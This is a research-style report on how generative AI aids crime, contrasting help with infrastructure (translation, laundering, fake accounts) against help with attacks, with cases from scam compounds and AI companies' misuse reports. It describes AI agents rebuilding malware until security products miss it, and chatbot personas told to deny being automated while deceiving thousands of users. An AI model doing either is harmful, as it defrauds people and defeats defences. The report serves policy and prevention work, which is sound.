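# AI and crime: help with criminal infrastructure compared with help with attacks

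## What counts as criminal infrastructure, attack capability and uplift

Generative AI means computer models that produce text, images, speech or code on request. Criminals use it in two broad ways. Some use it directly against the victim or the victim's computer, for example to find a flaw in a system or write the lie that gets someone to send money. Others use it for supporting work, such as answering customers, translating, opening false accounts and moving the proceeds. Researchers and AI companies disagree about which kind of help adds more to crime, and the answer affects where safeguards belong. The answer also depends heavily on what each category includes, which is easier to see by following an ordinary fraud from start to finish.

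### One fraud, from first message to laundered money

In January 2026 a US court sentenced Jingliang Su, a Chinese national, to 46 months in prison for helping to launder more than $36.9 million. A network working out of scam centres in Cambodia had tricked 174 Americans into sending the money. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Role in Crypto Scam Targeting Americans*, which does not mention AI, members of the network contacted strangers through social media, phone calls, text messages and dating services, and worked to gain their trust. They then recommended investments in digital assets and directed people to fake websites that resembled real cryptocurrency trading platforms. The scammers took the money and told victims that their investments were growing.

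The funds went from US bank accounts that the network controlled to a single account at Deltec Bank in the Bahamas. Su and others told the bank to convert them into Tether, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the dollar, and send it to a digital wallet in Cambodia. From there, associates paid the leaders of the scam centres.

The Justice Department's *Five Men Plead Guilty* (2025) shows the division of labour. Two men founded a company, Axis Digital, and opened the Bahamas account in its name; Su joined as a director. A fourth man managed a group in Los Angeles who registered shell companies (firms with no real business), opened US accounts and wired the money abroad. The fifth ran two of the bank accounts. None of the guilty pleas concerns persuading victims. In a related case, the Justice Department announced a 20-year sentence, in absentia, for Daren Li, who with others had laundered over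 $73 million from American victims. The list of defendants is a poor guide to who mattered most, since US prosecutors can probably reach a money launderer in Los Angeles more easily than a chat operator in Cambodia, but it gives an idea of how much work a scam involves besides deceiving the victim.

| Step | What the network did | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Registered companies and opened bank accounts | Infrastructure |
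| Contact | Messaged and called strangers in large numbers | Attack, resting on bulk labour and accounts |
| Persuasion | Won trust, recommended the investment, reported false gains | Attack |
| Fake trading site | Showed victims a copy of a real platform | Attack, resting on hosting |
| Collection | Took payments into US accounts | Infrastructure |
| Laundering and payout | Moved the money through the Bahamas and Tether to Cambodia | Infrastructure |

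Attack capability means the skills and tools a criminal uses against a victim or the victim's system, such as the ability to find and exploit a flaw or deceive a person. Criminal infrastructure means the goods, services and routine labour that many crimes draw on, such as shops, hosting (rented computers that run websites), customer support, translation, accounts and money laundering. In fraud, deceiving the victim is the attack, because it gets the victim to send the money without anyone breaking into a system.

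### Crime scripts and crime for rent

Criminologists have long laid crimes out in steps like this. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Derek Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science, where it meant the routine knowledge a person uses to get through, for example, a restaurant meal. A crime script is the sequence of steps that a type of crime requires, from preparation to spending the money. In professional car theft, one of Cornish's examples, the theft is followed by concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. Investigators can use the script to look for steps where someone could intervene, including those that police habitually neglect. Researchers now apply the method to online crime too. *An introduction to crime script analysis* divides the steps into precursors, commission, and resolution or departure.

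Different crimes share steps, and infrastructure is roughly the part that many crime scripts have in common. Cornish thought that measures against a shared step, such as breaking into premises, might eventually prevent several kinds of crime at once, but warned against generalising before anyone knew enough about how each crime worked.

Much of that common part is available through crime-as-a service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour to other criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace this trade to the difficulty of using hacking tools, which created a market in helping buyers configure them. Producers then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together. Much of the resulting work is customer service, maintenance and system administration, according to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, on the security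 blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

One service can support very different crimes. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, describes seven Latvian nationals whom police arrested in October 2025. They ran at least 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many SIM cards, with 40,000 cards linked to numbers in the names of people from over 80 countries. Customers bought phone numbers that did not lead back to them and used these to set up more than 49 million online accounts. Some customers committed fraud or extortion, and others smuggled migrants or distributed child sexual abuse material.

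Crime-as-a-service is a way of selling, and vendors use it for attack tools as well as infrastructure. ITPro's *Crime-as-a-Service lowers entry barriers to cybercrime world* reported that the criminal's toolkit Europol described in 2014 already included malicious software, supporting infrastructure, stolen data and the means to turn that data into money. So a tool or service that a criminal rented could be either infrastructure or attack capability.

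### Four cases on the boundary

Translating scam chats is the most important case for these definitions. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations, in which a supposed friend or lover leads the victim to a fake investment. Most were low-level workers, predominantly survivors of trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with victims and built trust, while the other 13% handled management, technology, laundering and the final extraction of money. Workers copied lines from prepared scripts, and specialist teams built translation systems on language models (AI that generates text).

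Deceiving the victim is part of the attack, while staffing and translating hundreds of chats is infrastructure. Translated messages do reach the victim, which is a reason to count translation as part of the attack. But translation only lets the same worker tell the same lie in another language, and it would serve the customers of an online drug shop equally well. The distinction is less clear when a model also turns a clumsy message into a charming one. That improvement makes the lie more effective, so it counts as part of the attack.

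A rented phishing kit is easier to divide into attack tools and infrastructure. Phishing is the use of fake messages and web pages to get people to hand over passwords or card details, and a kit is a ready-made set of such pages. LabHost rented out kits and hosting for the pages by monthly subscription, and some subscriptions offered a wider range of banks, postal services and phone companies to target. Europol's *Organised crime online* reports 37 arrests in the April 2024 operation against LabHost. The pages are attack tools because they deceive people, while the hosting and the subscription business are infrastructure. An AI model that wrote a more convincing page would be helping with the attack, and one that answered LabHost's support requests would be helping with the infrastructure, even though LabHost would be paying for both.

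Disguising malware, or malicious software, is repetitive work that many crimes need, as infrastructure is, but it counts as attack capability because its purpose is to defeat the defences on the victim's machine. Security products recognise much malware by known features, so its makers alter it until the products no longer detect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the company that develops the Claude models, describes an espionage group that did this with AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools). The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and modified and rebuilt any detected malware until it passed. Anthropic links the group to the Russian state. A vendor who disguised other people's malware for a fee would be selling attack capability as a service.

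Sorting stolen data can count as attack or infrastructure, depending on how the criminal uses the sorted data. Anthropic also investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment to keep it private. They collected passwords and access keys in bulk, tested them on live systems and graded them for resale value. Testing a key to get further into a victim's network is attack, while grading it for sale is infrastructure because it is part of cashing out, which means turning stolen data, access or funds into money the criminal can spend. One affiliate harvested credentials and also ran a shop for stolen payment-card records. A single AI session could sort data for both purposes.

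These definitions can decide the whole comparison. If all conversation with victims counts as attack, then 87% of the staff in that Myanmar division are attackers, and an AI system that replaces them is help with attacks. If conversation in bulk counts as infrastructure, the same replacement becomes the best available evidence that AI mainly helps infrastructure. To avoid settling the question by definition, we can look at what the AI changed. AI has improved the attack if a larger share of conversations succeed, and it has enlarged the infrastructure if the same staff hold more conversations at the same success rate. A network of more than 20 dating apps that Anthropic disrupted looks mostly like enlarged infrastructure. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, while a smaller number of real people, about one for every three personas, took the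 video calls that kept the deception believable. Some systems will do both, and then each effect needs its own estimate.

### Uplift: more harm than what?

Uplift is how much more harm a criminal can do with AI than with the best means available without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable, and calls for it to become a core measure of AI safety.

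Uplift depends largely on the baseline, meaning what a gang would use without the AI model. A trafficking survivor from a compound in Cambodia told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading website, with source code and versions for laptop, tablet and phone, cost a little over $200 on an ordinary shopping platform. An AI model that builds such a site saves the gang about $200 and a short wait, however good the site is. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled forum users got little from AI coding tools for a similar reason, since they already had ready-made scripts. Talking to victims without AI is much more expensive, because the gang has to house, feed and guard hundreds of people in buildings that police can raid. So the same model can give a gang almost no uplift in building the site and a great deal in talking to victims.

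Help with one step of a crime does not always help the whole crime. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang's chat staff can bring 100 victims a month to the point of paying, but its bank accounts can take only 60 payments before the banks close them. If AI doubles the output of the chat staff, the gang still collects only 60 payments. If AI opens enough accounts for 90 payments, the gang collects 90. The accounts are the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole operation, until their capacity passes 100 payments a month and the conversations become the bottleneck instead.

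Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. Its hacking cases include an example of speed, in which ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours, and one of scale, in which another affiliate used a single breached software provider to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. Anthropic does not define depth, but its examples suggest that it concerns how far an attacker gets into systems that would otherwise take specialist knowledge. Operators often did not understand the network they were in and left the AI to work it out. Speed and scale apply easily to infrastructure, since a criminal shop can open sooner and serve more buyers, but depth fits it less well.

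Vaccaro and colleagues' definition covers what a person becomes able to do, which a researcher can test by giving a model to some people and withholding it from others. Anthropic's definition covers harm that criminals actually did. Anthropic can see what they did with Claude, but it has to judge what the same people would have done that month without it. It also chose its most notable and novel cases and warned that they are not typical misuse.

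### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the claim that AI's help with infrastructure matters more than its help with attacks breaks into four premises:

1. Supporting work limits criminal income more than technique does.
2. AI is suited to that work, and criminals use it for that work.
3. What AI adds to attacks matters less.
4. Safeguards should therefore concentrate on infrastructure.

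Each premise is open to dispute, including the one about what limits criminal income. Hughes and colleagues say that difficulty automating administration, cashing out and customer management is a key barrier to growth for many cybercrime businesses. Anthropic says hacking is limited by the supply of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and of people skilled enough to use them. Both could be right if high-volume fraud and skilled intrusion have different limits, but then the premise holds only for some crimes.

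The evidence on use is also mixed. Gressel and colleagues found language models already in wide use inside scam compounds, whereas Hughes and colleagues, who studied underground forums and chat channels, saw little sign so far of widespread disruption. The findings differ partly because the forum study deliberately excluded serious organised crime, which includes the compounds.

The premise about attacks looks the most open to challenge in 2026. Anthropic concluded that AI had strengthened every layer of offensive operations, and that lone operators now ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. A defender of the premise can correctly reply that none of the operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the criminals' gain was cheap labour. But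 labour is not infrastructure. When a criminal uses it against a victim's network, it is attack capability by the definition above and has to be counted when assessing the premise.

The recommendation about safeguards could be wrong even if the other three premises hold, because requests for infrastructure tend to look like ordinary business. Anthropic found that the deception in the dating-app network was not visible in any single exchange, and that the instructions to the model read like those for a normal companion app. Safeguards do the most good where they prevent the most harm relative to the effort and the inconvenience to honest users. They may therefore do more good against a smaller problem that is easier to recognise.

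## What limited criminal businesses before generative AI

Long before generative AI, criminologists and security economists were asking what held online criminals back. Their answers are relevant to the first premise, that supporting work limits criminal income more than technique does. They also suggest where cheap help from AI would have been most useful to criminals.

### The office work of online crime

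Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), studied the daily work of people in the online underground. They held eleven interview sessions with people who ran or maintained booters, services that take a website or home internet connection offline for a fee by flooding it with traffic. They then searched more than 70 million posts from 25 cybercrime forums, going back to 2002, for descriptions of similar work elsewhere.

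The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious support and maintenance. A booter needs a website that tracks customers, takes payments and accepts orders. The largest booters ran dozens of servers, and someone had to rent and configure them, then move them whenever a hosting company banned them. Few competent people would do this job, and when one of them left, the booter could quickly lose its reputation and its customers. Other workers answered complaints from customers who had paid but could not work out how to use the service. On the forums, moderators approved posts by hand, dealt with abuse reports and banned spammers, often for nothing or for about $20 a month.

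The history of Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, seems to support the premise only in part. Its makers originally sold it for several thousand dollars a copy. After the source code leaked, nobody needed to buy it, but many users found it too hard to operate, so others began configuring and maintaining it for a monthly fee. Dull work like this overlaps a good deal with infrastructure, but some of it is attack work by the definitions used here. Examples include tailoring Zeus to a particular bank's website and the hours booter operators spent scanning the internet for machines to misuse.

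In the 2021 journal version, Collier and colleagues argue that boredom can drive people out of crime, although criminologists usually treat it as a reason people drift in. Running a booter appealed at first because operators could make money while playing video games. But the work taught them little, earned no respect from other hackers and offered no prospects. "After doing for almost a year, I lost all motivation," one provider said. Collier and colleagues suggest that repeated shutdowns may be more effective than their reputation implies, because each one makes the job more tedious.

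They give two reasons why nobody had automated this work. Companies that the services relied on, such as PayPal and internet providers, kept shutting them down. The operators also lacked technical skill, which complicates the premise, because it means a lack of skill caused some of the labour shortage. But the skill they lacked was ordinary systems administration, which has little to do with breaking into systems.

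Distrust also held criminals back. Someone who wanted to buy a tool had to find a seller in a community full of swindlers, with no court to turn to if the tool failed. Forums eased the problem with reputation systems and escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Well-organised groups could also overcome distrust. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry that now includes coders, managers, street criminals and their protectors, some of them in groups that resemble firms. Two examples are DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

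The interviews are better evidence of how people in these businesses spent their time than of what limited their income. Collier and colleagues also caution that established organised crime groups may work differently from the hacker underground they studied.

### Six stages of a criminal business

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) puts such limits into a general framework that treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Its model has six stages, which the table applies to booters.

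| Stage | What it covers | In the booter trade |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What makes the crime possible at all | Insecure machines that others can misuse, and gamers who want to disconnect their opponents |
| Barriers to entry | What a newcomer has to obtain | Infected or misconfigured machines, a website, a way to take payment |
| Paths to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first customers | Renting attacks to people with no skill, directly or through smaller resellers |
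| Bottlenecks | What holds growth back | Too few people able and willing to manage servers |
| Defenders | How far others get in the way | Hosting companies, payment firms and police who close services |
| Saturation | What finally stops growth | Competition for the same customers and machines |

A barrier keeps people out of a crime, and a bottleneck keeps existing criminals from expanding their operations. Help with a barrier therefore produces more criminals, many of them running small operations, while help with a bottleneck produces bigger operations.

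Criminals also have trouble paying for growth because they cannot raise outside investment and have to fund new products from profits. On Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and colleagues compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Lower running costs should therefore matter more to a criminal business than to a company with investors.

### Stolen passwords and the people who move the money

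Two Microsoft researchers argued that the bottleneck in bank fraud was getting the money out after the attack. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, start from Regulation E, a US rule under which customers who promptly report an unauthorised transfer lose at most $50. If a password were enough to move money out of an account irreversibly and without trace, any dishonest customer could send their savings to a second account of their own, report a theft and be reimbursed for money they still had. Banks offer the guarantee and stay in business, so such transfers must be hard.

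Thieves got round this with money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on criminal money. In a typical case, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule who thinks this is a work-from-home job. The mule keeps $900 and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank restores the victim's money and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The wire transfer stands because the mule made it in person and signed for it, so the mule loses the $8,100 that the thief gains.

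Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, gathered evidence that mules were scarce. Cisco had estimated that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every one the available mules could handle. Researchers watching a single network of infected computers had found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer. At that rate, this one network would have needed about 300,000 mules a year. Sellers also asked 5% or less of an account's balance for its login, leaving the rest for whoever could empty the account.

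A hypothetical gang might deceive 1,000 people a month into giving up their passwords but have enough money mules for only 50 accounts. Writing better messages that deceived 2,000 people would not raise its income, but recruiting twice as many mules would double it. For the same reason, a campaign that protected nine out of ten of the 1,000 victims would not reduce the gang's income, because the remaining 100 would still be twice as many as it could use.

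Real gangs would gain a little more from improved deception than this suggests, because a thief with more victims than mules can choose the accounts with the most money. This gain is limited, since thieves favoured transfers just under $10,000, the level above which a US bank must file a report. Gangs also recruited mules by deceiving them, so a gang that wrote more convincing job adverts would find more mules, and its skill at deception would then be helping to supply infrastructure.

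The low price of passwords could mean that mules were scarce, that sellers were dishonest, or both. In earlier work, Florêncio and Herley had attributed the low prices to cheating, since buyers who expect fraud will not pay much even for genuine goods. They also point out that the published figures are asking prices, and that they knew of no published account of anyone observing a completed sale. Their argument covers only US consumer bank accounts. It does not carry over directly to investment scams like the one whose proceeds Jingliang Su helped launder, where victims sent the money themselves, although that network also needed plenty of bank accounts. The bottleneck may also have moved since 2011, now that scammers can use what RUSI, the British defence think tank, calls specialised service providers.

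### Three banks behind the spam trade

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. They followed the links to shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and identified the businesses behind the shops. They also made more than 100 purchases, so their evidence does not depend on asking prices. One order for pills went through a website hosted in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey and a bank in Azerbaijan, and the parcel came from India ten days later.

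Transaction records for 76 purchases led to only 13 banks. Three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume.

Levchenko and colleagues found that merchant accounts, which let a shop take card payments, were much harder for spammers to replace than web addresses or hosting. A spammer could buy new addresses in bulk for under a dollar each and rent new hosting from about $30 a month. The researchers therefore did not think that closing addresses would achieve much, even though a single company had registered almost 40% of those advertised. They found no provider that would open a merchant account in under five days, even through an intermediary, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. Four months later, many of the shops were still using the same banks.

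The exact cost of replacing each resource a spam business used is uncertain, but the differences are too large for precision to matter much. Spammers needed technique to get messages past filters. After that there was little left to attack, because customers wanted the pills and paid for them. Better persuasion might have brought in more orders, but the shops still depended on a few banks to process the payments.

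### Conversations that lead nowhere

Email fraud depends more on labour. Sending a million messages costs very little, but somebody has to answer the replies. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) compares the many people a scammer works on without making any money to a detection system's false alarms. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains Herley's argument that the scammer's largest expense is dealing with people who reply, later realise what is happening and drop out. Mentioning Nigeria puts off most people who have heard of the scam, so the scammer wastes less time on them.

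A simplified version shows why this restricts the number of victims. If a fraction *d* of the people who reply eventually pay an amount *G*, and each conversation costs *c*, then answering everyone is worthwhile only if *d* × *G* is greater than *c*. If a victim pays $1,000 and a conversation costs $20 in labour, the scammer needs more than 2 payers in every 100 replies. If the conversation cost $2, 1 in 500 would be enough to break even, and groups previously not worth approaching would become targets. Herley, whose analysis also allows for how well the scammer can tell good prospects from bad, finds that the share of potential victims worth attacking falls sharply as they become rarer.

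Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. Novices may be copying an easy, familiar format while a few scammers with better stories earn more. That is a fair criticism of Herley's explanation for why scammers mention Nigeria, but unproductive replies would take up scammers' time whichever explanation is right.

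### What a cheaper step is worth

A shortage of money mules caps the number of accounts a gang can empty, while the need for labour usually just raises its costs. A gang with 50 mules cannot empty a 51st account until it recruits another, but a scammer can usually pay one more person to answer email. The benefit of making a labour task cheaper therefore depends on how much it reduces total costs.

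Suppose a step accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and becomes *k* times cheaper. Its cost falls from *s* to *s/k*, and everything else costs what it did before. The total therefore falls by

*s* − *s/k* = *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

The saving can never exceed *s*, however large *k* becomes. A large improvement in a small part of the business can therefore save less than a modest improvement in a large part. Making a step that accounts for 10% of costs free saves 10%, while making a 60% step twice as cheap saves 0.6 × (1 − 1/2), or 30%. The 60% step needs to become only 1.2 times cheaper to save 10%.

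A gang that cut its costs by 30% could do about 43% more business on the same budget, since 1/0.7 is roughly 1.43, and a 10% cut would allow about 11% more. But this holds only if money is the gang's only limit. The gang with 50 mules would get no extra payments from either saving and would keep more of what it took.

Reliable figures for *s* are hard to find. Most staff in the Myanmar scam division that Gressel and colleagues described talked to victims, which suggests that conversation was a large part of the cost. But headcount is a poor measure of cost when many of the workers are trafficked and the managers and launderers may take most of the money.

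### Where skill was the scarce part

Almost all of this evidence comes from high-volume crime. The premise looks much weaker for break-ins at well-defended companies or government departments. Collier and colleagues distinguish the mass market from small specialised teams, occasionally linked to state security services, that carry out a few very harmful attacks. Only a tiny core of people in the underground wrote exploits. Hughes and colleagues add that new kinds of exploit rarely came from the underground, because it lacked the research money and skills. Academics, security companies and governments produced them.

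That helps explain why technique did not hold back ordinary criminals, who could use what others had already made. It also means that anyone who needed something new depended on very few people. Suppose an extortion team can break into only two companies a month but could negotiate with 20 and launder their ransoms. Cheaper laundering would not bring it more ransoms, but a tool that doubled its break-ins would double its ransoms. The same calculation gives the opposite answer for the gang with 50 mules.

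State operations often have no cashing-out step. A spy agency wants documents and a saboteur wants a system to stop working, so neither needs money mules. Florêncio and Herley argued in 2011 that breaking in and getting away with money is far harder than causing damage. They therefore thought it was good news that hackers had turned to profit and were spending their effort on banks, which had centuries of experience with fraud. When money is not the aim, there is no comparable obstacle to prevent better attack skills from leading to more harm.

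It is hard to judge from news coverage how many crimes are limited by skill. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, because incentives favour presenting ordinary events that way. Skill-limited crimes are therefore probably rarer than headlines suggest, but even a few could matter, because one successful act of sabotage could do more damage than emptying many bank accounts.

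## Talking to victims: translation, scripts and persuasion

In fraud that depends on long conversations, staff spend most of their time talking to victims. If AI suits the supporting work of crime, as the second premise claims, language models should be useful here. The evidence that they make conversation cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that they make it more persuasive.

### From first message to last payment

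Gressel and colleagues divide a romance-baiting scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the first, workers set up profiles on social media and dating sites using identities bought for roughly $70 to $100 each. They send opening messages in bulk, often pretending to have texted a wrong number, and try to learn each person's job, family situation, daily schedule and experience of investing. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep raising doubts. This reduces the problem Herley described, that unproductive conversations use up labour.

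Workers then move the remaining targets to an encrypted chat app and write to them every day for weeks or months. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask many questions about it. The workers bring up investment gradually, as advice from a friend.

Once the victim trusts the persona, a senior colleague takes over as the closer. The closer introduces a fake investment platform and often lets the victim withdraw a small profit in real money, then presses for larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, the gang invents fees and system errors until the victim runs out of money or stops replying. Insiders at every level said gangs trusted only their most skilled people with this stage.

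### The compounds and their workers

At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to credible estimates in *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) summarised by UN News (2026). Satellite imagery shows that 74% of the compounds are in the Mekong region. By March 2025, traffickers had brought people from 66 countries into online scam centres.

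A scam compound provides offices, food and dormitories, sometimes for several companies at once, and its managers arrange protection from local authorities. The companies have human resources departments and formal training. They also beat or threaten workers who miss their quotas, and keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for basic amenities. *UN*, an article by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports a UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimate that tens of thousands of people had been trafficked into such work by April 2025. A raid that February in Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border, freed thousands.

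Police pressure has mostly moved the business elsewhere rather than disrupting it, according to UNICRI (2026), a UN research institute on crime. A UNODC official saw the syndicates' expansion abroad partly as a hedge against future crackdowns at home, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*.

How much AI can add depends partly on forced labour, which the gangs would otherwise use. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. Full automation therefore offered these gangs little saving in 2025, even counting the cost of housing and guarding so many people. But giving a captive worker a ChatGPT account cost very little and made the worker more productive. Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to automate more as model prices fall and raids make it harder to keep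 large buildings full of workers.

### What scam workers use AI for

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All 34 reported using ChatGPT daily, and 30 said that workers reached it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government, so they told staff to avoid Chinese models. Workers mostly copied text into the chatbot and pasted the result into their conversation with the victim.

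| Use of AI | Insiders reporting it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Translating messages | At least 75% | Cheaper conversation |
| Rewriting drafts in a chosen tone, such as that of an upper-class professional | At least 75% | Better persuasion |
| Drafting replies from the chat so far | At least 75% | Both |
| Swapping faces in short video calls | At least 75% | Both |
| Writing many variations of the opening message | Under 35% | Cheaper conversation |
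| Helping one worker answer several victims at once | Under 35% | Cheaper conversation |

Having one person answer several victims at once, the use most likely to reduce the number of workers, was still being piloted. Nobody described a gang that had automated the whole trust-building process. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so the fact that all 34 used ChatGPT does not mean that every compound did. It does suggest that many compounds used AI routinely.

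Records from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fit the interviews well. OpenAI (2025) reported banning a network, probably in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. Its recruitment messages were in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole, and most of its requests were for translation between Chinese and other languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another apparently Cambodian scam network that used AI to do its existing work more efficiently rather than to create new workflows built around AI.

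Translation was again the most common use in an operation that OpenAI named False Witness. Scammers posing as lawyers offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud, then asked for fees in advance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes requests for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Asking for American English mostly reduces labour costs, while the lawyer's style makes the lie more convincing. The same accounts also produced fake bar association membership cards to support the deception.

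Translation can also help gangs reach new victims. In *Tracking the unseen*, Seán Doyle and Giulia Moschetta of the World Economic Forum argue, without giving figures, that gangs that once kept to widely spoken languages can now target populations where their usual deceptions had failed. Free translation software existed long before ChatGPT, so the gain is more fluent messages and the ability to keep up a consistent voice for weeks. That gain is probably small for an English-speaking worker writing to Americans and large for a Chinese-speaking worker writing in Haitian Creole.

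Victims ask for a video call when they want proof that the person exists. Some gangs use a stand-in who resembles the persona's photographs, and face-swapping software lets almost any worker play that part. The software saves the cost of the stand-in and may also make the deception more convincing if the match is good. Imitating the voice or face of someone the victim already knows, such as a relative or employer, would be much clearer help with the attack, because a gang could not do this by hiring more chat staff.

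### A language model against human operators

Gressel and colleagues also ran the most direct test of persuasion, in which volunteers chatted with a person and a language model without knowing that either was a machine. They enrolled 32 people from a university community and its contacts, and 22 finished. Participants messaged each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Both partners followed an agenda adapted from real scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic.

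The AI partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o writing summaries and acting as a backup. To make the models seem human, the researchers built software that broke long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, went offline at night and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Each day's instructions included a summary of earlier days so that the model could refer to what the participant had told it.

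At the end, participants filled in questionnaires about trust. The AI partner scored higher overall, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.007). Its lead was clear on emotional trust and feelings of connection, but not statistically significant on reliability or on a scale of trust in online partners.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four).

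This is good evidence that a model can hold someone's trust for a week, but weaker evidence that it outperforms a scammer. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who took part as one of their ordinary work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably do better, which would narrow the model's lead. The two partners also recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app people preferred. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

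The experiment also left out the stage at which real scammers lose most people, because participants had agreed to talk every day, whereas a stranger can ignore a wrong-number text. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out because of the time involved or a lack of interest, and the results exclude them. On the other hand, the models date from early 2025 and newer ones are far more capable, so a repeat of the experiment might find a larger effect.

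Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI partner, and one called it a very good listener. The model may have won trust partly by giving more attention than a person with other work to do. If so, some of the apparent improvement in persuasion comes from the model's availability. A compound worker who manages dozens of chats cannot give each victim that much time, but could if AI handled most of them. The experiment cannot separate the model's skill with words from its availability. A version in which both partners exchanged the same number of messages with participants would help to do so.

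### Automated conversation in real scams

Some sellers promote AI to scammers for its charm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that wrote replies for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude, for its emotional intelligence, as the "high EQ model". It also generated images to improve profiles and supported scams aimed at the United States, Japan and Korea.

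The monthly users wanted help writing to victims, but Anthropic does not report how many victims they reached or how much they earned. The advertising shows that the seller expected customers to want more persuasive messages. It does not establish that the messages worked, because sellers of criminal tools have good reason to exaggerate. Anthropic emphasises the benefit to non-native speakers, who could now avoid the awkward language that often gives a scam away.

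In 2026 OpenAI reported a more complete system, a network it called Date Bait that probably operated from Cambodia. The network bought social media advertisements for a fake dating agency and aimed them at young Indonesian men, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation, before a "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks. The mentor was a person, but also relied on ChatGPT to write and translate messages.

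The gang used the same ChatGPT accounts for a great deal of office work. Chinese-speaking supervisors used them to communicate with Indonesian-speaking staff, analyse financial accounts and produce daily reports with estimates of how much the gang could take from each victim at the end of the scam. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

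OpenAI concluded that targeted advertising was a major cause of engagement, and that AI-generated content alone did not explain why some operations did better than others. The company has an interest in playing down its product's contribution, but its point about advertising is plausible because a chatbot can only persuade people who reply.

The dating apps that Anthropic disrupted went further, and they made money differently from a romance-baiting scam. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and bought in-app coins to get more. In an investment scam, the gang has to recover the cost of weeks of chat from a few large payments. The apps sold the chat itself, so each additional conversation could bring in money without anyone having to persuade the user to make a large transfer.

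Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks Anthropic examined, or about 170,000 a day. If a hired worker could send 1,000 messages in a shift, which is a guess, the studio would have needed about 170 people a day to match it. The 25,000 or more users received an average of no more than 94 messages each. The personas had instructions to deny being automated, deflect requests for calls and photographs, and take each conversation through a fixed series of stages.

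The real people who took the apps' video calls typed little, because a smaller model suggested three replies to each message and they tapped one. The studio paid them for each message, call and social media follow.

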